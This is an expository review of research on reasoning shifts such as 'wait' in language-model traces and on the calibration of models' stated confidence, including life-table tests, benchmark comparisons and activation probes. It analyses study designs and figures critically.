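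Further training can make the word "wait" more common. In the model OLMo-3, trial-and-error training raised its rate from about 5 to 12 per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). To find out what the word signals, Kou and colleagues gave this model either a series of correct steps or the same steps with one arithmetic error, and let it continue. The model wrote "wait" within two sentences in 73.7% of cases with an error and 25.4% of those without. Before the trial-and-error training, the figures were 47.1% and 19.9%.

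"Wait" is therefore evidence of a mistake, but not strong evidence. If one step in ten contained an error, only about a quarter of the "waits" would follow an error.

### A million traces

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro set out to test whether changes of approach help. Their formal definition of an Aha! moment applies to one problem and one checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model from some point in its training. It has three conditions:

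1. Every earlier checkpoint nearly always failed the problem.
2. Earlier checkpoints rarely changed approach while working on it.
3. At this checkpoint, attempts with a reasoning shift succeed more often than attempts in general, so that P(correct | shift) − P(correct) is above a chosen threshold.

With the thresholds that their search selected, fewer than 0.6% of problem-checkpoint pairs qualified on mathematics and crosswords. The rate is low partly because the definition requires the model to have a record of failure on the problem, whereas a person can have an Aha! moment on a puzzle they would have solved anyway.

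Most of the study concerns the broader category of reasoning shifts. The researchers trained three small models, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and saved checkpoints along the way. At each checkpoint, a model tried every problem eight times at each of four temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses the next token. All three models attempted MATH-500. The smallest also attempted 130 cryptic crossword clues and 500 boards of Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars around a grid to let one of them out. Together the models produced more than a million traces.

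A trace counted as containing a shift only if it included a phrase such as "wait" or "scratch that" and GPT-4o judged that the model had then dropped or corrected its earlier idea. Doubtful cases counted as no shift. 6.31% of the traces met this standard.

GPT-4o agreed well with the majority vote of human volunteers, but that check covered only 20 traces, and the volunteers agreed with one another at an average kappa of 0.42. A judge can also agree well with people on single items and still get a trend wrong. Kou and colleagues had experts label 60 sentences from OLMo-3 before and after trial-and-error training. By the experts' labels, the share of sentences that revised something rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. One AI judge agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.64, but by its labels the share fell from 26.0% to 12.9%.

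### Taking the pooled figure apart

In the study, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was right in 2.57% of traces with a shift and 16.44% of traces without one. These figures combine three very different tasks.

| Task | Traces | Share with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 320,000 | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Crosswords | 83,200 | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
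| Rush Hour | 320,000 | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All three | 723,200 | 7.6% | 2.57% | 16.44% |

The model almost never solved a Rush Hour board, with or without a shift, but Rush Hour supplied about 83% of the traces with a shift and only 41% of those without. This imbalance makes the pooled ratio misleading. The pooled success rate is more than six times higher without a shift, while the rate on mathematics alone is a little over twice as high. Traces with a shift still did worse on mathematics, by 18 percentage points. The pooled gap is smaller, at 14 points, because Rush Hour lowers both pooled averages.

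On crosswords, traces with a shift did better, by 10.5 points. That advantage is fragile. It was 28 points at temperature zero and became a deficit of 4.5 points at the highest temperature. At temperature zero the model always picks the likeliest token, so its eight attempts at a clue come out nearly identical, and a handful of clues could produce most of the advantage. The prompt also told the model to write "Wait, we need to reconsider" whenever a check failed, so some of these shifts were following instructions. (Another table in the paper gives a 6-point deficit for the same number of crossword traces, but the results at the separate temperatures add up to the 10.5-point advantage.)

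### Cause or symptom

Shifts might accompany wrong answers only because models change approach more often on hard problems. To check this, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro fitted regressions with a separate baseline for each problem, which in effect compares attempts at the same problem.

On mathematics, the gap shrank from 18 points to 8 for the smallest model, from 38 to 8 for the 7-billion-parameter model, and from 18 to 5 for the 8-billion-parameter model. On crosswords, the advantage shrank to 3 points, which could easily be chance. Much of the raw gap therefore comes from which problems prompt a shift.

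The remaining gap still doesn't show that shifts do harm. Some attempts at a problem go worse than others, and the experiment with planted errors showed that an attempt that has gone wrong is more likely to contain a "wait". Suppose smooth attempts succeed half the time and never contain a shift, while stuck attempts succeed 10% of the time without a shift and 20% with one. Every shift then doubles the chance of success, but traces with a shift are right only 20% of the time, while traces without one are right nearly half the time as long as most attempts go smoothly. A regression that controls for the problem can't correct for this, because attempts at the same problem differ in whether they get stuck.

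d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro themselves conclude that shifts are symptoms of unstable reasoning. One of their results fits this poorly. They measured the model's uncertainty by how widely it spread its probability over possible next tokens, and on mathematics the more uncertain traces had fewer shifts, not more. They suggest that a very uncertain model rambles without ever settling on a new approach.

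The set-up may also have made shifts look worse than they are. The mathematics prompt limited the model to 750 tokens, which left little room to start again. When the researchers ran DeepSeek-R1 with matching prompts, it got about 53% on MATH-500. DeepSeek, which allowed up to 32,768 tokens, reports 97.3%. The R1 comparison is therefore weak evidence of how shifts work when the model has room to use them. The frequency of shifts in R1 is also unclear, since the paper's main text gives a figure of no more than 0.25% and the appendix gives about 5%.

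### Making the model try again

Experimenters can separate the effect of reconsidering from whatever normally prompts it by controlling when the model reconsiders. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro reran each problem the model had answered with the added instruction "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." On mathematics, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The gain was less than half a point on crosswords and almost zero on Rush Hour.

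The counts of changed answers show where the gain came from.

| Model, on mathematics | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 32.2% | 40.6% | 23% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 55.1% | 61.1% | 34% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 44.2% | 40.0% | 22% | 37% |

The smallest model changed right answers to wrong ones at the same rate as it corrected wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose because it started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At those rates, a model that was right more than half the time would have lost accuracy by reconsidering. The 7-billion-parameter model did better than that, and Llama got worse.

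Reconsidering can clearly help, but these results don't show that the word "wait" is responsible. The researchers tried three other wordings, but in each they told the model that its work might be wrong. A neutral request for a second attempt would have separated the effect of the doubt from the effect of trying again. With all three wordings, the model was more likely to reach the right answer when it had been more uncertain the first time, which suggests saving second attempts for those cases.

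The result also doesn't show that the model's own shifts help, because a program that asks for a second attempt on every problem doesn't need the model to detect an error.

### Evidence that the language does something

*Understanding Aha Moments* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a more favourable account. It compares four models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output with ordinary chat models of the same sizes. The tasks were logic puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth, and arithmetic puzzles in which the goal is to reach a target number.

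The R1-style models wrote "wait", "hmm" and "okay" far more often than the ordinary models. As the arithmetic puzzles got harder, the R1-style models also became less certain, judging by the probability they gave to their own sentences, while the ordinary models showed no clear trend. Yang and colleagues argue that this style helps a model avoid "reasoning collapse", in which it mixes languages or repeats itself until it reaches its length limit.

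The comparison can't isolate the effect of the style, because the two groups of models also differ in everything else learned from R1's traces. The uncertainty measure also has a problem. On the logic puzzles, it showed the R1-style models becoming more certain as difficulty rose, perhaps because they kept restating the given facts, and a model gives high probability to text it is copying.

Individual traces show that "wait" can help or waste effort. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) tracks a small model's chance of success as it works through a competition problem. The chance drops twice, then recovers after the model writes "But wait" and corrects its reasoning. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes a trace with 17 "waits". The first two occur in useful reasoning, but a later one, written after the model has found and double-checked its answer of 49, sets off hundreds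 of tokens of pointless checking.

*Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (2025) measures this more generally, by estimating how much each step in a trace affects the final answer. In Kimi-K2.6, a large Chinese model, more than 30% of the steps on mathematics problems had almost no effect. Removing the least influential half of the steps largely preserved the model's performance. A sentence that reads like a correction may therefore have almost no effect on the answer that follows.

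### Models that read images

In *Aha Moment Revisited*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer questions about pictures, mostly geometry diagrams. An AI judge flagged any answer whose reasoning backtracked or checked its work, a looser standard than requiring a shift in reasoning. They concluded that such moments bring no measurable gain.

Their numbers are more mixed. In three of the five models, flagged answers were about 3 to 5 points more accurate than answers overall under what appears to be the same method of choosing answers. In the other two, they were 0.2 and 2.9 points less accurate. The figures for flagged answers are also the best across several methods, which biases them upward. The data neither establish nor rule out a benefit.

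To test how well models check their own work, Wu and colleagues had each one produce several answers, then either took the most common answer or asked the model to pick the best. With four answers per geometry question, one model scored 46.4% by majority vote and 27.5% when it picked the answer itself. A model this bad at recognising its own correct answers won't gain much from stopping to reconsider.

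### Current models

*AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication on current models. It uses rebus puzzles, one of the kinds of puzzle on which people's insights were right more often than their step-by-step answers. The study gave 400 of these puzzles to eleven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, and compared the first answer in each trace with the last. Comparing answers within a trace avoids much of the trouble with comparing good attempts and bad ones.

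In all eleven models, the last answers were more accurate than the first, by 0.6 to 11.4 points. This is compatible with the bad results for shifts in mathematics, because an attempt that needs correcting can improve and still be worse than average.

Guo and colleagues scored each stage of a trace on its answer, its use of the clues and the fit between them. Depending on the model, between 7.7% and 60.2% of the improvements made during an Aha! moment were lost in later reasoning. In a third to two thirds of the traces where a model identified a conflict, it never effectively revised its reasoning afterwards.

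Earlier reasoning seems to be part of what keeps a model on a wrong answer. The researchers took traces in which two Qwen models had reached a wrong answer and noticed a conflict, and deleted the reasoning up to that point. One model then kept its wrong answer 25% of the time instead of 57%, and the other 9% instead of 48%. But they found the right answer only slightly more often, 18% of the time instead of 10% for the first model and 16% instead of 11% for the second.

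These comparisons are less certain because AI models did much of the trace labelling, and two of those labellers agreed only moderately on individual events. Visible reasoning also ranged from an average of 105 characters per puzzle for GPT-5.6 Sol to more than 19,000 for Kimi K3, so for some models the researchers could see very little of what happened between the first answer and the last.

### How the two kinds of Aha! compare

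Psychologists ask people about several parts of the Aha! experience, and researchers have measured only some of them in models.

| Feature | In people | In reasoning traces | Measured in models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suddenness | The solution often seems to arrive all at once | A shift has a definite place in the text | Partly: a jump in the chance of success appears in single traces |
| Certainty | Higher for solutions that come with an Aha! | Reflective sentences tend to have lower probability | Indirectly, through the probability of the text |
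| Pleasure | Part of the feeling, for right and wrong solutions | Words such as "aha" can appear | No |
| Link to accuracy | Insight solutions are usually right more often | Worse on mathematics, unclear on crosswords | Yes |

A sudden "wait" in a model's reasoning doesn't necessarily mean that its chance of solving the problem changed at that moment. To measure whether it did, researchers would have to restart the model many times from just before and just after each "wait", across many problems, and compare how often it succeeds.

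People are more certain of a solution that comes with an Aha!, whereas Yang and colleagues found that sentences containing "wait" or "is that possible?" generally had lower probability than the text around them. Lower probability may suggest that the model is less certain, but it measures how predictable the words are, and none of the researchers in these studies asked a model how sure it was just before and just after a shift.

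There is no measurement of pleasure in language models. A model can write "aha" because the word was in its training data, and Guo and colleagues note that a reasoning trace can't establish whether anything like an Aha! moment happens inside the model.

The accuracy results for human Aha! moments and models' reasoning shifts are hard to compare because the two come at different points. People report an Aha! when they have a solution, and the feeling is partly a judgement that the solution is right. A reasoning shift marks a change of approach, usually because the last one looked wrong, and the model may not have a replacement yet. That is closer to a person realising that they are stuck. A model's statement that it has the answer would be a closer match to a human Aha!, but none of these studies scored those statements separately.

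## How accurate a model's stated confidence is

Researchers have tested stated confidence far more than words such as "aha", because anyone can collect it by adding a line to the prompt.

### How to get a number

For multiple-choice questions, Michael and colleagues had the model write up to 100 words of reasoning, then the letter of its answer, then a probability for each option. A program extracted the probability the model gave for its chosen answer.

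A model writes a confidence figure such as "0.85" the same way it writes other text, by predicting the next token, and nothing in that process forces the figure to match how often the model is right. Models also round as people do. On one question set, chat models, which don't reason at length before answering, gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of cases, and reasoning models did so in 61%. The figure can also change when the same question is asked again. In *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026), Claude's repeated ratings on the same question had a standard deviation of about 2 points on a broad exam-style test and 13 points on graduate-level science questions.

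Another method uses token probabilities. The researcher takes the probabilities of A, B, C and D just before the model writes its answer, and rescales them to add up to 1. Many companies don't give access to these probabilities, and the method works badly after written reasoning. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", almost all the probability goes to C, whether or not the reasoning was sound. For the three models where Michael and colleagues could compare the two methods, token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence and slightly worse calibrated. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that agreement between the two measures tended to rise with size in base models, which have only learned to predict text, but levelled off or fell in models tuned to follow instructions.

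The third method is to ask the same question many times and see whether the answers agree. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, used a version called semantic entropy. They collected ten answers, had a second model group those with the same meaning, and measured how widely the answers spread over the groups:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If all ten answers to "Where was Charles Babbage born?" name Cambridge, H is 0. If eight name Cambridge and two name London, H is 0.72. Calculating H doesn't rely on anything the model writes about its own confidence, but it takes ten answers, and it can't detect a mistake the model makes every time.

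In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that large models' token probabilities could be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and Stephanie Lin and colleagues trained a model to state its confidence in words. In 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues found that when models had been tuned on human ratings, their stated confidence was often better calibrated than their token probabilities. Miao Xiong and colleagues then tested a wider range of models and found that most overstated their confidence, though stronger models did better. They also found that a model could give one answer with 100% confidence and, when asked again, a different answer with 95%.

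### Hard tests and easy tests

Michael and colleagues preregistered their study, committing to their analyses in advance. The overconfidence they found across eleven models was mostly on hard tests, and most models were underconfident on easy ones. OpenAI's o3 answered 98% of reading questions from the SAT, an American college admission test, correctly but averaged 76% confidence. The small model Llama 3.1 8B answered 34% of logic problems from the law school admission test correctly but averaged 89% confidence.

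What matters is how hard the test is for the particular model. The same logic problems were easy for o3, which got 97% of them right and was underconfident there too, at 82%. (Only 86 of these problems remained after the researchers dropped any question that some model had failed to answer properly.)

Reading and logic questions differ in much more than difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval, a test in which they could change the difficulty and little else. In a typical question, they tell the model that an American man has lived to at least 25. The model then guesses his age at death and states how sure it is that the guess is within 5 years. The person's sex, the minimum age and the margin vary between questions, with margins of 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

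The researchers don't need to know when anyone died, because official life tables give the true chance that a guess falls within the margin. For a guess g and margin r:

P = Σ S(k) × q(k), summed over every age k from g − r to g + r

S(k) is the chance that the person reaches age k, and q(k) is the chance that someone of that age dies before their next birthday. The best possible guess gives the highest possible P, and the lower this maximum, the harder the question.

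On average, the five reasoning models' guesses had a 54.2% chance of being right and the six chat models' guesses had a 52.8% chance, both close to the average ceiling of 56.8%. The two groups differed mainly in confidence, which averaged 53.5% for the reasoning models and 66.5% for the chat models.

The researchers fitted a line to overconfidence against difficulty. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls as fast as the chance of success, and a slope of 1 means that confidence doesn't change with difficulty. The slopes averaged 0.17 for reasoning models and 0.73 for chat models. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so it was about as confident of being right to within one year as to within twenty.

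Some of the reasoning models may have memorised the life tables, which are public. An AI judge found that about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly used specific values from the tables, as did half of those from o3. It found almost no such use in the answers from the other two reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, but their slopes of 0.18 and 0.33 are still well below those of most chat models.

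### What any noisy judge would show

People show the same hard-easy effect, and psychologists have known since at least 1994 that much of it can arise without any bias. Suppose half of a set of questions are hard, with a 10% chance of success, and half are easy, with a 90% chance. A judge looks at each question, guesses which kind it is, and guesses correctly three times in four. Of the questions that look easy, three quarters are easy and one quarter are hard, so the chance of success on them is

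0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70%

On the questions that look hard, it is 30%. A judge who states these two figures is perfectly calibrated.

But this unbiased judge appears biased when the questions are sorted by their actual difficulty. On the hard questions, it gives 30% three-quarters of the time and 70% otherwise, for an average of 40%, which is 30 points too high. On the easy ones, its average is 60%, which is 30 points too low. The resulting slope is 0.75, about the same as the chat models' 0.73.

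So the slope alone doesn't show that a model is biased. But an unbiased noisy judge's average confidence would equal its average success, and its ECE would be close to zero. The reasoning models came near this, with an average ECE of 0.037, so their remaining hard-easy effect may be little more than noise. The chat models were further off, with an ECE of 0.150 and confidence 14 points above their success rate.

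Michael and colleagues don't estimate how much of the effect is due to noise, but their averages allow a rough calculation. From the hardest LifeEval questions to the easiest, the true chance of success rose by 82 points and stated confidence by 46. An unbiased judge with the same 46-point rise in confidence and the same average success as the models would be about 19 points overconfident on the hardest questions, whereas the models were 25 points overconfident. Noise could therefore explain at most about three quarters of their overconfidence on those questions. It may explain less, because the question states the margin, and a model that ignored it would show the same rise in confidence.

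Problems whose solution would be a breakthrough are among the hardest that people give a model. People call a problem important and open because others have tried and failed to solve it, and those failures are evidence of its difficulty that doesn't come from the model. In the example, the judge says 70% on a quarter of the hard questions and succeeds on only 10% of those. Anyone who knows that such a question is from the hard half should expect 10%, even though the judge succeeds on 70% of all the questions where it says 70%. Similarly, a model that is well calibrated over everything people ask it could be very overconfident on open conjectures, where Khaitan and colleagues did find high overconfidence.

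Models would need a good sense of difficulty to state their confidence accurately. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) had models rate the difficulty of problems from a graduate economics exam. The models recognised the very hardest problems, but their ratings of the rest were barely related to how often they solved them. Adding a red herring did the most damage to problems the model had rated as easy.

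### Newer models

The eleven models in Michael's study date from 2024 and 2025. A more recent comparison, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), tested fifteen models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions covered physical scenarios, exact arithmetic, the wording of famous books (such as the fifth word of a chapter of *Harry Potter*), and facts a model cannot know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

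Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model released at about the same time, had the worst, at 0.367. Five of the fifteen models did worse than the 0.1875 they would have scored by guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four kinds of question, so overconfidence isn't inevitable.

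The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as good confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 82.7% of the questions, so it could have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% every time. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, was right on only 70.5% but scored 0.105, whereas stating 70.5% every time would have scored 0.208. The volunteer's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than Gemini's did. But it is fairly obvious when one is guessing the colour of a kiosk, and less obvious when a proof is flawed.

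### Whether reasoning makes confidence more accurate

In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built from the same four base models. Each model had to place its confidence in one of ten ranges, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Across six question sets, the reasoning model was better on ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons.

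The other three comparisons went against the reasoning model only on AUROC, apparently because of the multiple-choice format. The ordinary models tended to state 95% when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it wasn't and they had to pick the nearest one. (In one version of the paper, two of the six reasoning models have identical figures to three decimal places in every test, so there may be a copying error and the count of 33 is less secure than it looks.)

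Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, also found large gains on mathematics and science, but on factual questions the smaller reasoning models they tested were worse calibrated than ordinary ones. Both studies tested the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B and a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning traces, which makes it easier to see why their results differ.

| Questions | Study | Accuracy, ordinary model | Accuracy, reasoning model | ECE, ordinary model | ECE, reasoning model |
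|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | Yoon | 71.8% | 72.7% | 0.129 | 0.042 |
| NonambigQA (facts) | Yoon | 51.7% | 49.1% | 0.297 | 0.195 |
| FreshQA (current facts) | Zeng | 35.2% | 36.3% | 0.438 | 0.483 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | Zeng | 5.3% | 7.3% | 0.623 | 0.702 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | Zeng | 9.7% | 65.7% | 0.752 | 0.240 |

On AIME, ECE improved mostly because the reasoning model solved more problems. If both models were overconfident throughout, average confidence was about 85% for the ordinary model and 90% for the reasoning model, a small change compared with the rise in accuracy.

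On the factual questions, both models had nearly the same accuracy, so changes in ECE must come from their stated confidence. Reasoning improved calibration on the two sets where the models knew about half the answers or more, and worsened it on the two where they knew far fewer. For example, SimpleQA includes a question about the year the mathematician Augustus De Morgan published an article called "Trochoidal Curve" in the *Penny Cyclopaedia*. A model that never learned the date can't work it out, but it can write a plausible argument for some year.

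Another difference between the studies is that Yoon and colleagues required an answer to every question, while Zeng and colleagues let models say "I don't know" and calculated ECE only from the questions each model attempted. This favours a model that declines the questions it would get wrong. On the two factual sets, the ordinary Qwen model declined 2,492 questions and the reasoning model declined 76. The reasoning model got 3.7% of the extra questions it attempted right. But the difference in declining explains only part of the gap in ECE, because the reasoning model's ECE was still higher on the questions that both models answered (0.640 against 0.591).

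Model size also seems to matter. On SimpleQA, the much larger DeepSeek-R1 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.324, compared with 0.515 for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same company.

### More reasoning from the same model

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how longer reasoning affects calibration, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high effort. They write in the abstract that reasoning models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning, but on average over their question sets, more effort improved both accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% and calibration error (ECE) fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE rose much more, as the models grew more confident in their wrong answers.

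This fits the comparison of the two Qwen models. Accuracy rises to match a model's confidence when extra reasoning leads it to the answer, but confidence may rise even when the model can't find the answer. That would be bad for research problems a model can't solve, because hours of extra reasoning could raise its confidence and do little else. However, SimpleQA tests memory, and none of these studies tested whether confidence also rises when a model fails to prove something.

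Longer traces usually come with lower confidence, which seems to contradict this. Zeng and colleagues found that accuracy and confidence on science questions both fell as traces got longer. But the model chose how long to reason, so, as with reasoning shifts, harder questions could explain much of the link. Mei and colleagues instead raised the effort on the same questions. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found no consistent link between changes in length and changes in confidence.

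Other tests of effort have also given mixed results. On ConfidenceBench, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. *QuantSightBench* (2026) asked models to forecast quantities as ranges, and more effort generally improved them, though GPT-5.1 gained little. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), effort had no consistent effect. The ranges in that study should have contained the true value 95% of the time, but no model's did so more than 44% of the time at any level of effort.

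The content of a model's reasoning may affect its calibration more than the length does. Yoon and colleagues removed one kind of content at a time from the traces of the reasoning model in the table, then asked the model again for its answer and confidence. Removing the passage in which the model assessed its own confidence raised ECE on TriviaQA only from 0.042 to 0.063. Removing the alternatives it had considered, along with its backtracking, raised ECE to 0.161, slightly worse than with no reasoning. Adding "Wait" to the end of traces to make models continue didn't reliably improve calibration.

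Looking for flaws in the reasoning can also improve calibration. Mei and colleagues gave a model's reasoning trace to a fresh session and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The average expected calibration error (ECE) rose slightly with a neutral request and fell when the request was to find flaws. But the gains were for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident.

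The split between models persists in newer ones. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after answering. On mathematics, Claude's forecasts were no better than chance at separating the problems it would solve from those it wouldn't (AUROC 0.50), but its judgements after answering reached 0.79, and its ECE fell from 0.188 to 0.108. On logic puzzles, GPT-5.4's ECE fell from 0.483 to 0.286, while Claude's rose from 0.341 to 0.472, so Claude's confidence was better calibrated before it answered.

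### Confidence without any working

Podolak and Verma asked whether a model already has an estimate of its own reliability that it can report, or has to try out answers first to form one. They gave DeepSeek R1-32B, the reasoning model in the table, 270 questions ranging from school arithmetic to obscure facts. They controlled how long it reasoned by cutting it off at a fixed number of tokens, or adding "Wait" if it stopped before that.

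With no reasoning, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance. With a few hundred tokens of reasoning, this rose to about 0.80. Average confidence stayed near 95% for right answers and fell to about 80% for wrong ones, which is still very high. On factual questions, 200 tokens of reasoning raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 while accuracy hardly changed, so the improvement there didn't come from better answers.

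Semantic entropy, calculated from ten short answers without reasoning, had an AUROC of 0.88. Podolak and Verma point out that ten answers use about fourteen times as many tokens as one. With a similar number of tokens for reasoning, stated confidence came close to semantic entropy on factual questions (0.84 against 0.89) but not on mathematics (0.73 against 0.86).

They also gave the reasoning traces to another model, GPT-4o-mini, and had it predict R1-32B's answers. GPT-4o-mini's uncertainty about those answers predicted R1-32B's errors almost as well as R1-32B's own stated confidence did (AUROC 0.841 versus 0.851). Podolak and Verma conclude that R1-32B has no hidden estimate to report, and that its stated confidence summarises the alternatives it has written down.

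The first half of that conclusion is too strong. The 0.56 comes from pooling different kinds of question, and is lower than the separate figures for facts (0.66) and mathematics (0.59). Yoon and colleagues tested the same model without reasoning on 1,000 trivia questions and got an AUROC of 0.69, which is weak but well above chance. A model may also contain information it doesn't state, and only a study of its activations could rule that out.

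The test with the second model also has a flaw. R1-32B was prompted to keep reassessing its confidence while it reasoned, so the traces contain remarks such as "I'm pretty confident about that", and GPT-4o-mini could have relied on those instead of the alternatives. The experiment still shows that a confidence figure given without any working is a poor indicator of whether this model is right.

### Confidence that nothing is missing

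Some problems require finding every solution. A proof by cases, for example, fails if it leaves out a case. A model has finished such a problem only if there is nothing left to find, and checking the solutions it already has doesn't establish that.

In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of problems in which a model must find every solution, such as every course timetable without a clash, or every subset of a list of numbers that adds up to a target. For example, the subsets of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 that add up to 6 are {1, 5}, {2, 4} and {1, 2, 3}. A model that lists only the first two has perfect precision, because both are correct, but its recall is 67%, because it found two of the three solutions. The researchers had a program find every solution in advance, then compared each model's stated confidence with its recall.

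On the timetables, all three non-reasoning models (from the Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT families) had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 78%. They found few of the solutions but stated high confidence, even as the number of possible solutions grew. Reasoning models did better in every family. OpenAI's o4-mini had an ECE below 10%, but the two open models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1, were still above 56%.

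How accurate the models' confidence was depends on what they took the confidence question to mean. On the subset problems, Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode had a recall of 21% and an ECE of 68%, which implies an average confidence of about 90% if it was overconfident throughout. Its precision was 86%, so that confidence was nearly right if the model was rating whether the subsets it listed were correct. This doesn't explain the timetable results, where the same calculation gives a confidence of about 87% but precision was only 55%.

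When an ordinary model had finished its list, the researchers added "Wait, there may be other solutions", and both precision and recall improved. They also ran Qwen3-8B 32 times on each problem and combined the lists, weighting confidence by how often each solution appeared. Recall on the timetables rose from 10% to 50%, so a typical single list missed most of the solutions the model found across all 32 runs. The ECE fell from 77% to 64%.

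## Why stated confidence departs from what the model's internal state predicts

When a model states 95% confidence on a problem it will fail to solve, its activations may not distinguish that problem from ones it can solve. Any warning then has to come from another source, such as a check on the answer. Alternatively, the activations may contain a better estimate than the one the model states, and researchers could extract that estimate or train the model to state it.

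Podolak and Verma argued that R1-32B had no hidden estimate to report, but they worked from the model's text alone.

### What a probe recovers

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) gives the usual formula for a linear probe:

p̂ = σ(w · r + b)

Here r is the list of activations at one layer and one position in the text, w is an equally long list of weights, b is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers fit w and b on some questions and test the probe on others. The weights w define a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the probe's output depends only on how far r lies along that direction.

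Miao and Ungar fitted one probe to predict accuracy and another to predict stated confidence, using three model families with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured the success rate on each problem by having the model answer it 50 times. They measured stated confidence by asking the model to rate its chance of solving the problem from 0 to 100, without solving it. On held-out problems, the best accuracy probe for a Qwen model explained 55% of the variation in success rates, and the best confidence probe explained 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

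Miao and Ungar compared the two probes' weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 for weights pointing the same way, 0 for weights at right angles and −1 for weights pointing in opposite directions. The similarity stayed below 0.04 at every layer, about what two random directions would give. One might expect similar weights if the stated figure were a noisy copy of the internal estimate.

A cosine near zero doesn't prove that the two signals are unrelated, though. Suppose two activations always rise and fall together, and one probe uses only the first while the other uses only the second. The probes' outputs can be identical even though their weights are at right angles.

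In an appendix, Miao and Ungar compared whole groups of directions. The strongest correlation between any combination of accuracy directions and any combination of confidence directions was 0.40, and at most layers it was between 0.23 and 0.36. When they removed ten confidence directions from the activations, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96% of its explanatory power. So the two signals are weakly related, and most of the information about success in the activations isn't reflected in the confidence the model states.

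The relationship between confidence and accuracy in the model's activations also depended on the prompt. Miao and Ungar compared the average difference in activations between high and low confidence with the average difference between high and low accuracy. When the model only had to rate its confidence, the cosine similarity between the two differences reached +0.26. When it also had to solve the problem, the similarity fell as low as −0.63.

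The researchers call this the "reasoning contamination effect", but the name doesn't fit the experiment well. The model has to give its rating before its solution, and they recorded its activations before it had written anything. The difference therefore comes from being asked to solve the problem, not from reasoning about it. The result doesn't contradict the finding that a few hundred tokens of reasoning made R1-32B's confidence much better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

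### Turning confidence up and down

A probe can find a pattern in activations that has no effect on what the model writes. To test for an effect, Miao and Ungar changed the activations while the model was stating its confidence. They first asked each question in eleven versions, including one with no note attached and one with a note telling the model to assume it was probably wrong. They then averaged the difference in activations between confident and unconfident ratings of the same question, which gave them a direction they could add to the activations or subtract from them.

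Unmodified, Llama had an average confidence of 45% on mathematics problems. Subtracting the direction at the strongest setting lowered this to 18%, and adding the direction at that setting raised it to 86%. The direction found on mathematics also changed Llama's confidence on trivia, from 6% at the strongest subtraction to 77% at the strongest addition. Qwen's confidence on trivia changed much less, from 53% to 64%.

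The model's chance of solving the problem stayed the same throughout, so stated confidence can change on its own. But each comparison was between ratings of a single question, so the direction can't contain information about how questions differ in difficulty. It can be used to change the stated confidence, but it doesn't explain why a model is more confident about some questions than others when nobody intervenes.

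For each question, the researchers then chose how far to push the model's stated confidence so that it would, on average, match the accuracy probe's estimate. On mathematics problems, expected calibration error fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

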